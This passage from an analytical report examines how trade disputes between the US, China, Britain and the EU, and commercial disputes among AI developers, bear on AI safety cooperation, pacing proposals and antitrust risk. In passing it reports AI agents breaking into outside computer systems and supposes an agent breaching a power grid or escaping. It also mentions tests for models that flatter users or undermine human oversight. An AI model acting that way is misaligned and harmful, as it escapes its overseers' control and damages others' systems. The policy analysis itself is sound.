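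| Tariffs | Both wanted to avoid a return to the rates of 2025 | A truce lasted until 10 January 2027, and the two had agreed on a $30 billion framework for tariff cuts |
| Taiwan | China wanted the United States to limit its support for the island | Xi warned that the relationship could suffer setbacks |

China does seem to have been withholding concessions, but in trade. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, told Reuters that the Chinese had learned to keep their promises step by step instead of all at once. In the Reuters reporter's analysis, holding back concessions gives Beijing leverage if Washington takes a tougher line. The slow farm purchases and rare-earth shipments are consistent with that analysis.

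China also has much stronger ways to put pressure on the United States than cancelling AI talks, whose loss hardly any American company would notice. American carmakers and weapons manufacturers need rare earths, and in October 2025 China announced sweeping new controls on them, shortly after Washington had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Within about a month, each side had agreed to suspend its measure.

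### The terms China set in August

On 30 August 2026, three weeks before the New York round, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster set out terms for the talks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Before any "substantive" discussions, the account wanted the United States to prove that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. It also wanted the participants to decide jointly what counted as a genuine security threat and what was merely technological competition. The post criticised Anthropic, which had blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services the year before on national security grounds.

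The Chinese government often uses this account to signal official thinking. But the terms did not come from a ministry, so China could abandon them without embarrassment.

The demand for equal rules is bargaining over the terms of the shared AI safety effort, whereas Brevia's demand for an end to the steel tariff seeks a concession on another matter. The demand for a joint definition of security threats could also affect chip controls. The United States justifies these controls as a security measure, and a joint definition would give China a say in whether they qualify. However, the connection to chips is an inference from the post, and China did not state it as a condition for talking.

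On 7 September China said the two sides were in contact about AI, according to the government portal China.com.cn. The New York round went ahead less than two weeks later, with no public sign that the United States had met the August terms. Either those terms were an opening position, or China did not regard the September exchange as substantive.

A commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), argues that the two governments deliberately kept their technology disputes out of the talks. It reports that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said chip export controls were not on the agenda. On 8 September, American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's. China replied and still attended the talks. If this account is right, the two governments used the trade talks to discuss AI but kept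 that discussion separate from their technology disputes.

On 16 October China proposed to restrict or ban exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them involving AI, according to KSL, an American broadcaster. The restrictions could cover models with at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The Commerce Ministry said the measures would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. They would also keep advanced Chinese technology away from foreign rivals, which makes it hard to tell security from competition. They might also make it harder for Chinese developers to let foreign researchers test their largest models.

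### The chip rules of 16 November

The US Commerce Department released new restrictions on AI chips three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The rules aim to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside the United States and from obtaining processors through Singapore and several other countries, according to *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Beijing had been expecting tougher rules since earlier that month, when Nvidia's chief executive, the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls, resigned amid a spying scandal.

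On 17 November the Chinese Commerce Ministry said that the rules ran counter to understandings between the two leaders, and that China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted. The Bloomberg report mentions no specific countermeasure and no threat to the AI talks. The suggestion that the dispute might "colour" those talks comes from Bloomberg. Five days earlier, an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily had supported the dialogue but called it a contradiction for the United States to promote cooperation on AI while limiting high-tech exports to China.

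The Treasury helped shape both the chip rules and the AI talks. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the chip rule that the Commerce Department released. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, also leads the American side of the AI dialogue. He was well placed to judge how the rules might affect the talks, but he could also trade one for the other without consulting another department.

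The Shenzhen summit went ahead as planned on 19 November, the day the new chip restrictions took effect. The next day, Bessent said in a television interview that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that no major military operation should begin without human involvement and that competition over AI would not affect this (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

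VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. China's account of it also differs. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua, China's state news agency, as saying that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". That covers more than military decisions, but it describes a proposal by Xi rather than an agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. The 2024 Lima statement covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments had put it in writing.

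The leaders' broader intentions are also unclear. Mint cites a Fox News report in which Trump said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, but VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

### Did the dispute delay or weaken the talks?

If the chip rules weakened the talks, the talks should have produced less than the two sides expected before 16 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The reported result was a spoken understanding on military AI, which looks like less than Bessent expected.

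But expectations were already low. Also on 10 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that officials had held technical conversations about safeguards and had nothing to announce, according to the Indian news agency IANS. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, had said after the September summit that its limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. The chip rules may have made the result slightly worse, but they aren't the reason it was modest.

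There is little sign of a delay either. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November and that officials were preparing it within the trade talks. On 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the round as due that month. A meeting on 27 November would have come eleven days after the chip rules and met the deadline in both September texts. Whether it took place is unconfirmed.

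Meanwhile, the trade dispute continued on other fronts:

- Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping licensed H200 chips to China, as Global Times reported. Bessent said China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own.
- On 25 November the Hong Kong outlet HK01 reported that Washington was preparing tariffs against 16 trading partners over excess industrial capacity. It expected the rate for China to stay at 20% or less, within the truce.
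- On 26 November the Chinese Commerce Ministry condemned the tariffs and reserved the right to respond, according to 黄 and 谢 (2026), in *商务部：坚决反对美对中国等经济体加征301关税*.
- China extended its suspension of some export controls on goods with military uses until 27 January 2027, according to VietnamPlus' *Trung Quốc kêu gọi Mỹ "duy trì sự phát triển ổn định"* (2026).
- On 30 November, American agencies warned companies about new Chinese regulations. Sky News Arabia reports that Washington also accused Beijing of failing to ease rare-earth supplies as promised.

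Both governments used tariffs, chips and minerals to retaliate, complain and make small concessions, but as far as the public evidence shows, they left the AI dialogue alone. By contrast, China suspended climate talks in 2022 and arms control talks in 2024 over Taiwan. One reason may be that the chip rules did not involve Taiwan's status, which China treats as more serious. Another is that Xi wanted a successful summit in China, and cancelling part of it would have spoiled it.

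### Britain's technology deal

The clearest case of a government holding back AI cooperation over trade is between two close allies, the United States and Britain. They signed a Technology Prosperity Deal covering AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy in September 2025, during Trump's state visit. In mid-December, the *Financial Times* and the *New York Times* reported that Washington had suspended it. American officials were frustrated with Britain's progress on a separate trade agreement from May 2025, and their complaints included Britain's food standards, digital services tax and online safety rules.

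Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that work would resume once Britain had made substantial progress on its trade commitments. Britain had already accepted a link to trade when it signed the technology deal, which was to take effect alongside progress on the trade agreement. Britain therefore had little basis for complaining that the United States had broken its word, though it could dispute how much progress it had made.

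The United States withheld government cooperation. The investments that American companies had announced during the visit, worth about £31 billion, were private decisions and did not depend on the deal. A trade official might think the suspended part provided modest leverage, because it was mostly plans for joint research.

Safety work was a small part of the deal. Under it, the two governments' AI testing bodies, the British AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, were to exchange staff and develop better ways to measure what advanced models can do. A suspension could have delayed a staff exchange or a new joint project. However, the institutes already had a separate agreement from April 2024, and in 2025 both tested safeguards for OpenAI and Anthropic. The December reports did not mention any halt to that work.

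This is probably the closest any government has come to withholding a contribution to AI safety to win a concession on trade. It also shows how having two separate agreements can limit the harm. The institutes' first agreement had no clause about food or taxes, so its terms gave neither government a reason to stop the joint work over a trade dispute. If the 2025 deal had replaced it, that work would have depended on the same condition as everything else in the deal. The deal was still on hold at the end of 2025, when British officials expected further trade talks in the new year.

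### Pressure on European digital rules

The European Union faced a demand to change its laws in return for lower tariffs. In a joint trade statement in August 2025, the EU and the United States promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The European Commission insisted that this promise did not cover its main laws on online platforms. Four days after the statement, Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations hurt American companies.

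In November 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went to Brussels and tied lower tariffs on steel and aluminium to changes in European digital rules. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, called this blackmail. Under Oye's test, whether it was blackmail depends on what the United States would have done about steel if Europe had no digital rules to change. The August statement had said only that the two sides would consider easing steel tariffs through quotas, so the United States was not breaking a firm promise.

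Most of the American complaints concerned social media, app stores and taxes. The rules closest to AI safety are in the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that since August 2025 has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. On 19 November, five days before Lutnick's visit, the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit decisions, but left the requirements for the most capable models in place.

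American pressure may have encouraged this delay, but there were other causes. Dozens of European companies had asked for a pause that summer, and the technical standards that would explain how to comply were late. A government that wants to relax a rule anyway can present the change to a trading partner as a concession. The evidence does not show how much of the delay, if any, the United States obtained by bargaining.

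Europe also used trade measures to push back. In January 2026, Trump threatened tariffs on several European countries that opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland, a Danish territory. The European Parliament responded by suspending its work on the tariff cuts that Europe had promised the previous August. Trump withdrew the threat within days. Neither side used safety research or AI model testing as leverage, even though the dispute concerned an ally's territory.

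Europe is still under pressure because the EU is among the 16 trading partners facing the new tariffs over industrial capacity. These tariffs partly replace earlier ones that the US Supreme Court struck down in February 2026.

| Case | What one side withheld or threatened | What it wanted | Was safety work affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and China, November 2026 | China threatened unspecified countermeasures | An end to the new chip rules | No public sign of it |
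| US and Britain, December 2025 | The US suspended a technology deal | Progress on a trade agreement | Possibly some planned joint work; earlier cooperation had its own agreement |
| US and EU, November 2025 | The US held back lower metal tariffs | Changes to digital rules | No change to rules for the most capable models; cause of the wider delay disputed |

### Did trade bargaining make the AI talks possible?

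These cases can support an argument that trade bargaining puts AI safety at risk. He Lifeng and Scott Bessent have to carry on the AI dialogue while they argue about tariffs. Neither government has announced a permanent staff or separate calendar for the dialogue. If the truce collapsed and the trade meetings stopped, the AI dialogue could stop too, even if neither side had made a demand about AI.

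But the dialogue might not have existed without those meetings. Trump and Xi had strong commercial reasons to meet three times in a year, and AI could be added to the agenda with little extra effort. The Geneva talks of 2024, which less senior diplomats ran, had no such support and ended after one round. The 2026 dialogue began with a vice-premier and a treasury secretary, and both presidents endorsed it within a week.

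The difference in rank could matter as much as the connection with trade. An official who can speak directly to the president can get an agreement on AI faster than a diplomat who has to consult several departments. The same official could have done this in meetings separate from the trade consultations, but the consultations provided a reason to meet and a group of people who already knew each other.

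They were not enough by themselves. Seven earlier rounds of consultations passed without an AI dialogue. Between the first rounds and the eighth, Mythos appeared and OpenAI's agents broke into outside computer systems. Huxiu adds another possible cause, a CNN report from 18 September that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese cargo ship that spring because an AI system wrongly concluded it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The New York talks began two days after the report. Neither government has connected the two events, and Huxiu's commentary relies on how close the dates are. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests that Trump is also more comfortable with the discussions because he is confident in America's lead.

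Most likely, recent incidents gave the governments a reason to talk about AI, and the trade meetings gave them an opportunity. This is weaker than the linkage Tollison and Willett described, because there is no evidence that either side gave up anything on trade to get the dialogue. In the earlier example, Brevia accepted inspections because it received computing time. Here, both sides seem to have wanted a way to discuss AI that required little of them, so neither had to offer the other anything in return.

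Because the dialogue was not offered in exchange for soybeans or chips, there would still be a reason to hold it if either were not delivered. The practical danger is that it could lose the people and meetings it depends on. Reuters reported that Trump and Xi were expected to put off extending the truce until the Group of 20 summit in Miami, where they are due to meet on 14 and 15 December.

### How much could either side withhold?

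By early December 2026, the United States and China had promised each other very little that would count as a contribution, so neither had much it could threaten to withhold.

| Type of contribution | What the two governments had publicly promised |
|---|---|
| Money | Nothing |
| Staff | Nothing beyond the officials needed for talks |
| Information | A channel for incidents, with no public threshold or duty to report; Bessent also expected an exchange of testing practices |
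| Inspection access | Nothing |
| Computing power | Nothing |
| Restraint | A spoken understanding on military AI, which appears only in the American account |

Neither government had agreed to limit how it trains or releases models. The main proposals to jointly slow development have come from the developers.

China would therefore lose almost nothing by suspending the dialogue, so a threat to do so would be credible. But the United States would also lose little, so it could easily ignore the threat. This may be the main reason neither side has used the dialogue as leverage. The talks survived the November chip rules, but with so little at stake, that is weak evidence that a more demanding agreement would survive a similar quarrel. An agreement that let Chinese inspectors into American data centres would give both sides much more leverage.

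The incident channel is the exception because it is rarely needed but could suddenly become valuable. If an AI agent from one country broke into a power grid in the other, the first country's officials would need to explain quickly that they had not ordered an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, writes that it is unclear how either government would currently give the other that assurance. If such an incident had a 2% chance of happening in any month, suspending the channel for three months would mean about a 6% chance of an incident while it was closed. The country whose grid was breached would also be more likely to suspect an attack, since relations would already be bad enough that one side had suspended the channel.

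Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful when tensions are high, but will last only if both sides can protect the sensitive information that passes through it. A report that an agent has escaped might reveal what the model can do or where a company's security is weak. A government might therefore report late to protect this information, and its partner would find it hard to tell whether the delay was really about tariffs. A channel used by technical staff with a fixed list of reportable incidents would make such suspicions less likely than one that runs through He and Bessent, whose next deadline is the end of the trade truce on 10 January.

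## Joint commitments among AI developers and their commercial disputes

Frontier developers have promised more for AI safety than the American and Chinese governments have promised each other. They have also sued one another, cut off rivals' access to their models and funded opposing political campaigns. In most of their safety promises, each company says what it will do itself and takes on very few obligations to the others.

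### What the developers have promised

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a framework explaining what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not do so. The frameworks were due by February 2025. xAI had published only a draft by then and faced no penalty. Each company sets its own thresholds, so it can keep the promise with a lenient framework.

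The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, comes closest to giving developers obligations to one another. In March 2025 its members, which by then included Amazon and Meta, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities in their models.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more demanding plan on 12 September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) summarises its three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are independent experts with the same kind of access as employees. Second, democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI. Third, the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, and OpenAI promised to match it. *AI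 Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that evaluators from organisations such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would see a company's internal systems, training processes and safety practices. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. *Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter article, describes the accord as 308 words long, with "should" used throughout and no deadlines or penalties. It argues that every signatory already had the controls described in the accord and had publicly asked for more. Amodei views the accord more favorably and says it advocates steps similar to his own.

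| Promise | Companies | What each company contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Sixteen at first | A published safety framework, and restraint if risks exceed its own thresholds |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, March 2025 | The forum's six members at the time | Information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities |
| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Inspection access for outside experts |
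| White House accord, September 2026 | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Nvidia | Monitoring of models, an internal verification team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Statements of 30 November 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | Anthropic: a delay in training. OpenAI: regular figures on its models' progress |

### The proposals of 30 November

Amodei's second essay outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and limits on the pace of the most capable models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet UA.News, adds that companies would have to assess a model before training it, before using it internally, and before selling it. A regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous.

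The speed limit is the most unusual element. A longer Chinese version of the article, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, describes an initial waiting period of about 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly stronger new model to improve its successors. It also describes a 14-day wait after each model finishes training, during which the model could do safety work but not research meant to increase capabilities. To enforce either rule, inspectors would need to know what a model was working on inside the company, which is much harder to check than a release date.

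Anthropic has also given something up in advance. It postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reported the delay in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and UA.News gives the details. The company moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued, so it will recover some of the lost time.

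A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence, though these limits could rise as safety methods improve. Their second principle, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains, is that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, developers would have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing.

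OpenAI proposes to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations, so a lower figure is better. OpenAI has published its own figures. It has also asked other laboratories to publish theirs, as Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the large developers, notes in his newsletter.

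OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently. Suppose one laboratory's software divides a passage into 100 pieces and its model has a perplexity of 4. Another laboratory's software divides the same passage into 80 longer pieces. If its model gives the whole passage the same probability, its perplexity is 4^(100/80), or about 5.7. The two models predict the passage equally well, but the second looks weaker and might miss a threshold that the first had met. The companies would need a common test before they could use perplexity to judge one another.

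Grande (2026) reports that the two companies' leaders made their calls separately. Anthropic's delay does not depend on OpenAI doing anything, so OpenAI cannot threaten to derail it in a commercial dispute, but it also gives OpenAI no incentive to slow down. OpenAI complains that it is making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, and that pausing work on its most capable models in September had a "real competitive cost". Without a reciprocal promise, a company that pauses has no assurance that others will follow.

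### Disputes that could spread

Several of these companies are in litigation with each other. *X Says OpenAI Can't Nix IPhone Placement Antitrust Case* (Koenig, 2026) describes a suit by the social media company X and SpaceXAI over OpenAI's deal to put ChatGPT into Apple devices. In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had obtained trade secrets by hiring xAI's engineers. Such cases could produce a side bargain. For example, SpaceXAI could offer to drop a suit if OpenAI kept quiet about a failed safety audit. They could record the dropped suit in a confidential settlement, and the other developers might never learn of OpenAI's promise to keep quiet.

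Developers also depend on one another for supplies. Google owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing power, although the two compete for customers. A supplier that delayed deliveries during a price dispute could slow its customer's safety tests and other work. An acquisition can also quickly turn a customer into a rival. In June 2025, Anthropic restricted the coding company Windsurf's access to its AI model, Claude, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf.

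Their political interests also differ. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Brockman has helped fund a rival group that opposes separate AI rules in each state. Companies can support the same safety principle and still disagree about whether a state or Congress should write the law.

### Cutting off a rival: Claude and Cursor

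In early August 2025, WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had used its coding tools in breach of its terms, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard in the industry and that its own models remained available to Anthropic.

Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Weeks later, on 27 August, the two companies published the results of tests they had run on each other's models. Anthropic had looked for behaviour such as flattering users, helping with misuse and undermining human oversight. OpenAI had tested, among other things, whether Claude followed its instructions and whether it made things up. Each company had relaxed some safeguards so that the other could test its models properly.

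Anthropic withheld a commercial service but, by its own account, continued its safety contribution. OpenAI did not respond by refusing to publish, but the companies had done the testing before the cutoff, so publication required little further cooperation. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, said the two events were unrelated. A second round of tests, begun during the dispute, would have been much better evidence that safety work can continue during such a dispute.

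The exception is also difficult to enforce. A tester who learns where Claude fails can use the results to improve a competing model, and a safety team's requests may look much like a product team's. Anthropic decides which uses count as safety and can change its mind. A fixed agreement on which teams may run which tests would limit how much a commercial dispute could influence that decision.

The second case involves Cursor, a coding tool that lets customers choose among AI models from several companies. After SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, bought Cursor, OpenAI said on 28 August 2026 that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the date. OpenAI would lose sales through Cursor but would stop supplying a rival's product. The developers' commitments in Seoul and at the White House did not include selling models to coding companies, so ending the sales does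 not by itself withhold anything from the common effort.

A month after OpenAI's announcement, Brockman and Musk both signed the White House accord, which required almost nothing of them. They signed even though Musk's companies were suing OpenAI over the Apple deal.

In neither access dispute did a developer withhold a promised safety contribution to win a commercial concession. Less visible cases could still have occurred, because outsiders would have almost no way to know if a company reported one fewer vulnerability through the Frontier Model Forum in retaliation for a lawsuit.

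### The antitrust suit

A joint slowdown also creates a dispute with customers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four consumers used it to sue Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of agreeing to improve competing products more slowly. They argue that a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable, and they want an injunction and triple damages.

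The complaint relies on public statements. Amodei wrote that some safety conversations between companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's reply as proof that they meant to go ahead. They neither allege that the safety concerns are fake nor object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for rules, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

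SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and move the claims to private arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed both efforts, according to *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026) describes the latest reported ruling, which refused SpaceXAI's request to be separated. The ruling concerned who would be in the case, not whether anyone broke the law, and the suit was still only a proposed class action.

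The outcome of an antitrust case depends heavily on which legal test the court applies. *Antitrust Law's Per Se Rule* (The Monopoly Problem, 2026) explains that in most cases the plaintiff must show that the defendants have enough market power to harm competition, and that their conduct does or could harm it. For some kinds of agreement, courts use a stricter "per se" rule, which requires no proof of market power and largely presumes the harm. Holland & Knight warns that a pacing agreement could look like a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation.

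An agreement to limit competition may be illegal even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful. AI developers who agreed to compete less for the sake of safety would have to explain why their case was different.

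### Why rivals avoid firm terms

The features that would make a pacing agreement enforceable would also make it look more like a cartel. In Green and Porter's model, a cartel depends on agreed limits and punishments. If developers wrote down a maximum training run size or a release date, a plaintiff would no longer have to infer an agreement from essays and social media posts.

Monitoring is risky because developers would need to see one another's computing power, training schedules and release plans, which they could also use to coordinate prices or products. An independent evaluator can reduce this risk by reporting only whether a company has complied.

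Compensation would probably be the most dangerous term. If one developer is far behind schedule on safety and another is ready to release a model, a payment could persuade the second to wait, as in the earlier exchange of inspections for computing time. But courts already view similar payments with suspicion in the drug industry, where a patent owner sometimes pays a competitor to delay a cheaper medicine.

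The potential damages are large enough to affect what companies will sign. Suppose a joint pause is worth 10 to a developer, and explicit terms and monitoring would raise the chance that it holds from 50% to 80%. The terms and monitoring are then worth 3. If they also create a 10% chance of losing a lawsuit over damages of 12, which the court triples to 36, the expected legal cost is 3.6, so the developer does better with a vague promise that is more likely to fail. Without the tripling, the expected cost would be 1.2, and the developer would choose the explicit terms.

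The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already limits damages in this way for joint research ventures that notify the government. Holland & Knight considers the act's protection only partial, and the act is a poor fit for an agreement to do less research.

Antitrust law also discourages some harmful side bargains, because a developer that paid a rival to ignore a dangerous release would be creating evidence against both of them. But the law adds risk to the firm terms, monitoring and compensation that an honest agreement might need.

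*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects the responses of current and former officials, most of whom were sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

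Kanter is right about much of what the companies have promised. In 2014 the two agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and much of the Frontier Model Forum's work is similar. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. But as Mondaq notes, the 2014 statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate on capabilities, release dates or the pace of development, which are the subjects of Amodei's proposals.

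Official guidance could help without a new law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) surveyed competition experts. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance, such as a prompt answer from the Justice Department when companies describe a plan and ask whether the department would challenge it. One respondent who opposed any exemption admitted that fear of legal risk can discourage useful cooperation. A favorable answer would make government action less likely, but customers could still sue.

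Developers also face legal pressure to slow down. *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026) reports that on 12 November nonprofits asked a California court to freeze advanced AI development at five companies. A law requiring every developer to slow down would avoid much of the antitrust problem, since each would be obeying the government instead of an agreement with its rivals. American law generally protects companies that lobby together for such a law, even if they would profit from it.

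### Are safety rules a benefit for large firms?

That protection matters to critics who think developers want rules for the wrong reasons. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was using fear of AI to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. If he was right, a safety rule would be a kind of side payment to large developers that harms smaller ones and their customers.

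A $20 million outside audit would cost a company with $20 billion in sales 0.1% of its revenue, but a company with $50 million in sales 40%. *Incumbent Advantage* applies this reasoning to the White House accord, which says that its measures may make sense to codify into law over time. If that happened, the signatories would have written rules that they already satisfied, while smaller companies and developers of openly available models would have to hire the staff and build the systems to comply from scratch. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

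Slowing down may also save the leading companies money. UA.News cites Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, who argues that each new generation of models costs far more than the last. He think a slower race would therefore give investors a clearer path to profit. Anthropic's share price rose 16% on the day Amodei announced the delay, less than two weeks after the company went public. The rise is weak evidence for Albergotti's view, because on the same day a broker recommended the shares and Anthropic joined a major stock index.

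Defenders reply that the rules Anthropic supports do not look designed to exclude start-ups. The main duties in SB 53, a California law that Anthropic endorsed in 2025, apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that complying with it should not protect companies from liability. A company seeking only to protect itself would probably want the opposite on both points.

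UA.News also reports a more general reply from the economist Alex Tabarrok. He thinks real capture happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors, whereas the argument over AI is taking place in public and most people distrust the industry. Business loses influence as an issue becomes politically important. The companies might therefore fail to get the law they want, but they could still be trying to get it. In October 2026 a leaked draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress gave critics new grounds for criticism, and one of its main lobbyists promised to revise the provisions on whether federal law would override state law.

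Both sides may be partly right, since a rule can both reduce danger and weaken competitors. A developer that profits from a safety rule has more reason to keep supporting it when other disputes arise, just as Arden would keep supplying computing power if the sale were profitable. But the developer also has a reason to favour requirements that are expensive for others over ones that would restrict its own best models. It may also have a reason to overlook another established developer's breach, if a scandal might bring stricter rules for both.

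The charge is harder to dismiss while the scope of the proposed law is unclear. Amodei says the rules should cover only companies at or near the frontier, but he gives no threshold in computing power or capability and would leave that to a regulator. If the threshold covered only a handful of companies, the costs would fall mostly on the firms asking for the law, but a much lower threshold would give those firms the advantage Sacks described.

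## When to link issues and when to keep safety separate

States negotiating an AI safety agreement have to decide which other issues, if any, to link to it, because a link can strengthen the agreement or expose it to disputes over those issues.

### What countries can lose by voting to link

Carraro and Marchiori's *Endogenous strategic issue linkage in international negotiations* examines whether countries would voluntarily link two negotiations. In their model, one agreement supplies a public good, such as lower emissions. The other supplies something that members can largely keep for themselves, such as the results of joint research. The countries first vote on whether to combine the two, which requires unanimity. Each country then decides whether to sign, and finally sets its policies. All the countries are identical, and any country can join or leave freely.

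The research agreement attracts more members than the emissions agreement because outsiders miss most of the benefits. A combined agreement is between the two in size. More countries cut emissions, but fewer may do research, since some that wanted only the research won't cut emissions to get it.

Suppose ten states face a similar choice. Three would sign a safety agreement alone, all ten would sign a research agreement alone, and seven would sign a linked agreement covering both. A state outside the three-member safety agreement gets a benefit of 3 from it without contributing, and would get a net benefit of 5 as one of seven members. It would get 6 from research among ten states but only 5 from research among seven. With linking, it therefore gains 2 on safety and loses 1 on research, so it votes in favour. If it lost more than 2 on research, it would vote against.

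In the model, a country votes for linking only if its worst result with a link beats its best result without one, so linking is hard to approve. A less cautious government would agree more often, and Carraro and Marchiori note that majority voting would also make approval easier. But they leave out the extra work of negotiating two subjects at once. The model's countries are identical, so they have no reason to make exchanges where each side wants something different, such as inspections for computing time.

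### Creating deterrence or only moving it

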